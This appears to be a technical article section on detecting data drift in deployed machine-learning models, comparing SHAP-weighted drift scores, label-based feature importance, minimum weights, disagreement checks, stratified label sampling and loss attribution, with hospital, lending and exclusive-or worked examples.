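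A better model can become possible even though the existing one hasn't got worse. Suppose the hospital starts to record whether patients smoke, a field that used to be blank, and nothing else changes. The PSI of that field is infinite, because every record has moved out of the "missing" bin. The patients, their risks and the predictions don't change, so neither does the model's expected loss. But developers could now train a better model that includes smoking.

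## Can other weights or added checks close this gap?

To close the gap, a monitor must give weight to features that the model ignores but the outcome depends on, preferably without raising alarms about the many ignored features that don't matter. The weight could come from a different kind of SHAP value, labelled reference data, or a fixed minimum. Developers can also add checks outside the weighted score, including some that use production labels once they arrive.

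### Conditional SHAP values

The nursing-home feature had SHAP values of zero because the last section used interventional SHAP values, which treat hidden features as independent of the known ones. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend this choice in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. They view a model's inputs as causes of its output, so an input's relevance should depend on how the output would change if someone set that input by hand and left the others alone. If the model ignores the input, this change is always zero.

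Conditional SHAP values also use what one feature reveals about another, so an ignored feature can get credit. Take the model f(x) = x₁, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and have a correlation of r. A SHAP value averages the effect of revealing x₂ over the two possible orders:

| Order | Interventional effect of x₂ | Conditional effect of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
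| x₂ first | 0 | r · x₂ |
| x₂ after x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0 | r · x₂ / 2 |

Revealing x₂ first changes the expected value of x₁ from 0 to r · x₂. Once x₁ is known, x₂ adds nothing. Janzing and colleagues consider the resulting credit for x₂ a flaw, because it suggests that the model depends on a feature it doesn't use.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional values were zero, but conditional values gave it credit because it was correlated with the inputs. In a second test, on loan data, they let applicants lower their predicted risk by resetting the features with the highest SHAP values to the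 average. Interventional values worked much better, since resetting a feature that the model ignores doesn't change the prediction. In a third test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a drug, and conditional values identified more of the 40 than interventional values did.

Someone who monitors drift cares about the model's errors, which depend on both the model and the data. Suppose the mean of x₂ rises by δ in production, x₁ stays the same, and the monitor keeps the reference data as its baseline. The average conditional SHAP value of x₂ then rises by rδ/2 and that of x₁ falls by the same amount, so the monitor can detect the shift even though no prediction has changed.

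But the harm from a shift in x₂ depends on how much x₂ adds to x₁ in predicting the label, and r only measures how closely the two features are related. If the label is x₁ plus noise, the shift is harmless, so the alarm is false. If the label is x₁ + x₂ plus noise and the two features are independent, the predictions become too low by δ on average, but the SHAP values of x₂ are still zero. The hospital example has the same problem, because oxygen and nursing-home residence are independent.

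Conditional values do help when a model uses a stand-in. In the last section's example, the model predicts x₁ and the label is x₂, two binary features that are equal in training but independent in production. With the reference data as the baseline, the conditional SHAP value of x₁ is

x₁ − x₂/2 − 1/4.

The conditional value of x₁ is always 0.25 or −0.25 in training. In production it is 0.75 or −0.75 in half the cases, so its average size doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. The interventional value of x₁ is 0.5 or −0.5 equally often in both periods, so its distribution doesn't change. However, the conditional values would change in exactly the same way if the label equalled x₁, and the model would still always be right.

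Conditional values are also hard to compute. They require a model of how the features depend on one another, and the computation needed for exact values grows exponentially with the number of features. In the gene test, Chen and colleagues assumed a normal distribution and used an approximation, but the preparation still took six hours on a 2018 laptop. After that, explaining each new case is quick.

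### Weights based on the label

A more direct approach is to weight each feature by how much it helps to predict the label. Shuffling the feature can't measure this if the model ignores it, because neither the predictions nor the accuracy would change. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) instead compares the best possible predictions from all the features with the best possible predictions from all but one. *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026) defines the result as

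importance = (lowest expected loss without the feature) − (lowest expected loss with it).

This importance is a property of the population and doesn't depend on the deployed model. Analysts estimate it by training two flexible models on labelled reference data. The estimate's confidence intervals are reliable only if both models approach the best possible predictions fast enough as the data grow. Roughly, 16 times as much data must more than halve the models' error. Establishing that a feature has no importance is also hard, and a monitor would need to know this before dropping the feature. One solution is to estimate the two models' losses on separate halves of the data.

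Some tools already use a simple label-based weight, such as DataRobot's ACE score for external models, which would give the nursing-home feature some weight.

In the hospital example, adding the nursing-home feature lowers the best possible mean squared error by 0.0081, and adding oxygen lowers it by 0.0056. Scaled to add up to one, these reductions give weights of 0.59 and 0.41. The nursing-home feature has a PSI of 0.88, so the weighted drift rises from zero to 0.52, which should trigger an alarm.

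The result is less reassuring if nursing-home patients were rarer in the reference data. Suppose that in each case the model ignores the feature, its predictions are correct on average for the reference patients, and the share from nursing homes then rises to 50%:

| Share in reference data | Importance | Scaled weight | PSI | Weighted drift | Underestimate of average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
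| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 12.0 points |
| 1% | 0.0009 | 0.14 | 2.25 | 0.31 | 14.7 points |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.016 | 3.45 | 0.05 | 15.0 points |

The weighted drift falls as the harm grows, because importance shrinks with the feature's variance in the reference data.

The feature's effect on risk doesn't depend on how common nursing-home patients are, so a monitor can do better by using the model's expected loss for each kind of patient, as in the expected-loss identity. In the reference data, the existing model's mean squared error is 0.105 for patients from home and 0.312 for those from nursing homes. When half of the patients come from nursing homes, the estimate is

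0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 0.312 = 0.208,

which is the model's true error after the shift. No production labels are necessary. This is the reweighting that Leest and colleagues tried on the music-streaming service, extended to a feature that the model doesn't use. It still requires someone to choose the right feature, and the risk given both features must stay the same. The reference data must also contain enough relevant cases. With 10,000 patients and a share of 0.1%, the estimate for nursing-home patients would rest on about ten people.

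If importance is measured by removing one feature at a time, two identical features each get a score of zero, because the model loses nothing when only one is removed. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) presents SAGE, a method that uses Shapley values to divide predictive power among the features, so duplicates share the credit. But if analysts apply SAGE to the hospital's deployed model, the nursing-home feature still gets no credit, because it adds nothing to that model's predictive power. For the feature to receive any credit, they would have to apply SAGE to another model trained on all the recorded features.

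Neither importance nor reweighting works for the exclusive-or example, because x₂ never varied in training.

### A minimum weight

A monitor can also give every feature a minimum weight, whatever the labels suggest. With a minimum of 0.10, the lender's four features from the earlier example get these scores:

| Feature | PSI | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application channel | 0.88 | 0.10 (raised from 0) | 0.0880 |
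| Income | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.0600 |
| Years in current job | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.0125 |
| Debt ratio | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.0120 |

The application channel moves from last place to first. The weights now add up to 1.10, so the weighted mean rises from 0.085 to 0.1725/1.10 = 0.157. A minimum weight also works for the exclusive-or example, where x₂ has a Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance of 1 and gets a score of 0.10, but it doesn't help with the stand-in, because no single feature's distribution changes.

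The right minimum weight depends on the number of features. Suppose a model uses four features and ignores 96. If each ignored feature has a weight of 0.10, the ignored features make up 91% of the total weight, and the weighted mean is close to the ordinary mean of the ignored features. If they instead share a total weight of 0.10, each gets about 0.001, and a PSI of 0.88 in one of them adds less than 0.001 to the weighted mean. Checking each ignored feature's score separately is therefore better than including the scores in an average.

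Adding checks produces more false alarms. Singh (2026) measured this increase in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* by drawing 30 daily batches at random from a US census data set with 14 features. Nothing had shifted, so every alarm was false. The PSI used ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test used a significance level of 5%.

| Cases per day | Days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 | Days with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov alarm |
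|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

If every feature had ten evenly filled bins, chance would cause almost no PSI alarms in batches of 150, so features with rare values probably caused most of the alarms at that size. Larger batches solved the problem, and the PSI could still detect some shifts. With 200 cases a day, it detected a gradual 20-year shift in age on 84% of the days after the shift began, but a five-year shift on only 40%.

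The Kolmogorov–Smirnov figures are suspiciously low. Even one test a day at the 5% level should give about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and 14 independent tests a day should give alarms on about half the days. Singh also reports that correcting for the number of tests greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without the correction. This may be because the software applied a correction in both cases.

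A minimum weight causes fewer false alarms than a full check of every feature, because it works like a higher threshold. If the lender raises an alarm when a feature's weight times its PSI exceeds 0.05, an ignored feature with a weight of 0.10 needs a PSI above 0.5. In batches of 50 with ten evenly filled bins, chance produces a PSI above 0.5 about 0.3% of the time, compared with 35% for a PSI above 0.2. But with 100 independent ignored features, at least one would exceed 0.5 by chance in about a quarter of the batches.

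Larger batches reduce these accidents, but they also make real, harmless changes easier to detect, so they don't reduce alarms about those changes. Singh's test for false alarms includes no such changes. A lender's data would contain many. For example, a new form might change how applicants enter their job titles. A minimum weight doesn't distinguish these harmless changes from one that makes applicants riskier.

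### Reading feature drift and attribution drift together

Instead of putting everything into one score, a team can compare two. Taly and Sato recommend combining attribution monitoring with monitoring of the features' distributions, partly because of the exclusive-or example. The examples so far suggest how to read the four possible results:

| Feature drift | Attribution drift | Possible explanation | Next step |
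|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A feature the model uses has changed | Check whether the higher or lower predictions are justified |
| Yes | No | The model ignores the feature, or doesn't respond to this change in it | Check whether the feature is related to the model's errors |
| No | Yes | The relationship between features has changed | Look at groups of features together |
| No | No | Nothing has changed, or only the link between inputs and labels has | Wait for labels or obtain some |

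The second row includes both the frailer hospital patients and the harmless shift in Mougan and colleagues' unrelated feature. Reference labels can often distinguish these two cases. In the hospital's reference data, the death rate among nursing-home patients is 27 percentage points higher than the model predicts. For a feature unrelated to the label, the model's average error would be about the same at every value of that feature.

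The fourth row can include deliberate attacks. Solozobov notes that fraudsters adapt their methods while keeping their transactions statistically similar to legitimate ones, so neither score would change.

Combining checks works best if each combination of results leads to a different response. If a monitor instead raises an alarm whenever any check does, the false alarms add up. Four independent checks that each give a false alarm 5% of the time would together give one 19% of the time. *FMMO*'s combined alarm, described earlier, went off in every setting. Taly and Sato don't measure how well their combination works, which is common. Naveed and colleagues found no formal evaluation in 45 of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool.

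*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents another label-free check, D3M, which monitors disagreement between predictive models. In the exclusive-or example, a model that predicts x₁ and one that predicts x₁ exclusive-or x₂ are both perfect on the training data but give opposite answers for every production case. Their disagreement shows that the training data don't determine which answer is right. It doesn't show that the deployed model is wrong, since the two models would disagree just as much if the label were always x₁.

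D3M is designed to raise few alarms about harmless shifts, and its developers report good results on standard benchmarks and a large set of hospital records. Comparing models can help with a feature that the monitored model ignores only if at least one of the other models uses it. If the hospital trained ten models on oxygen alone, they would all miss the change in the patients.

### Labelling a sample

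When an expert can supply a label on request, a team can measure the error rate directly. The difficulty is that good models make few errors. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, include a private data set on which the model is wrong only 0.44% of the time, so 1,000 random labels would reveal about four errors. Their method chooses the cases more carefully:

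1. Divide the production cases into groups, for example by predicted class or by the value of a feature.
2. Give each group a share of the labels equal to its share of the cases.
3. Within each group, make cases more likely to be chosen if the model seems likely to be wrong, for example because it is uncertain.
4. Obtain the labels, and give each error less weight if its case had a high chance of selection.
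5. Average the groups' error rates in proportion to their size.

Without the fourth step, the sample would contain too many difficult cases, which would bias the estimated error rate upward. The next table compares the method with importance sampling, which leaves out the grouping. Each figure is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the method, so a figure of 1.42 means random sampling would need about 42% more labels for the same precision.

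| Data | Labels | Importance sampling | With groups as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 50 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default | 500 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Handwritten digits | 80 | 3.44 | 2.20 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 750 | 1.62 | 1.59 |

On MNIST, a larger set of digits, the combined method reached 8.97 with 100 labels. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that grouping helps only under certain conditions, and it didn't help in the last two rows.

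Errors from an ignored feature are hard to target in this way, because the model may be confident about the cases it gets wrong. In the exclusive-or example, the predictions don't show that the production cases are unusual. The estimate is still unbiased if every case has some chance of selection, but it may need more labels than random sampling. Grouping cases by ignored features that have drifted is a sensible precaution. In the hospital example, estimating the average underprediction would then take about 12% fewer labels, and the groups would also show which patients are affected.

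In the hospital example, the gap between predicted and actual deaths is large enough that about 80 random labels would give an 80% chance of detecting it. But the hospital would still have to wait a month to learn which patients died. Sampling reduces labelling work when the answer already exists, as with a scan that a radiologist can read again, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a future event.

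### Attributing the loss

Once labels arrive, a team can look for the features behind the errors. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019; published in a journal in 2020 as *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*) does this by computing SHAP values for the model's loss instead of its prediction. A negative value means the feature lowers the loss for that case, so a change from negative to positive suggests that the model now relies on misleading information from that feature.

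The researchers simulated the deployment of a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. Partway through, they swapped the codes for operating rooms 6 and 13. The overall loss didn't reveal the swap, but the loss attributed to the room 6 feature rose clearly when it began. An average over all procedures can easily hide a fault that affects only two rooms. The method also revealed two real problems: a temporary fault in the hospital's records that affected the general-anaesthesia feature, and a gradual change in how long a heart procedure took, which turned a helpful feature into a harmful one.

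The model used all of these features. With interventional values, which the researchers used for the loss, an ignored feature always has a loss attribution of zero, because revealing it changes neither the prediction nor the loss. The next table breaks down the hospital model's mean squared error. The baseline is the error the model would make if it gave each patient the prediction for a random reference patient.

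| Part of the error | 10% from nursing homes | 50% from nursing homes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.13660 | 0.21940 |
| Oxygen | −0.01125 | −0.01125 |
| Nursing-home residence | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0.12535 | 0.20815 |

The entire increase is in the baseline, so the attributions don't identify any feature as the cause. In the exclusive-or example, they would lead an engineer to investigate the wrong feature, x₁, whose distribution hasn't changed. With a loss of 1 for each wrong prediction, the attribution of x₁ goes from −0.5 to 0.5 and that of x₂ stays at zero.

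A simpler analysis works better for these two examples. The team can compare the model's average error across the values of every recorded feature, including those the model ignores. In the hospital's production data, the death rate is 3 percentage points lower than predicted among patients from home and 27 points higher among those from nursing homes. In the exclusive-or data, x₂ is 1 in every production case, so the team has no other value to compare within production. But if it adds the labelled training data, it can see that every error occurs where x₂ is 1.
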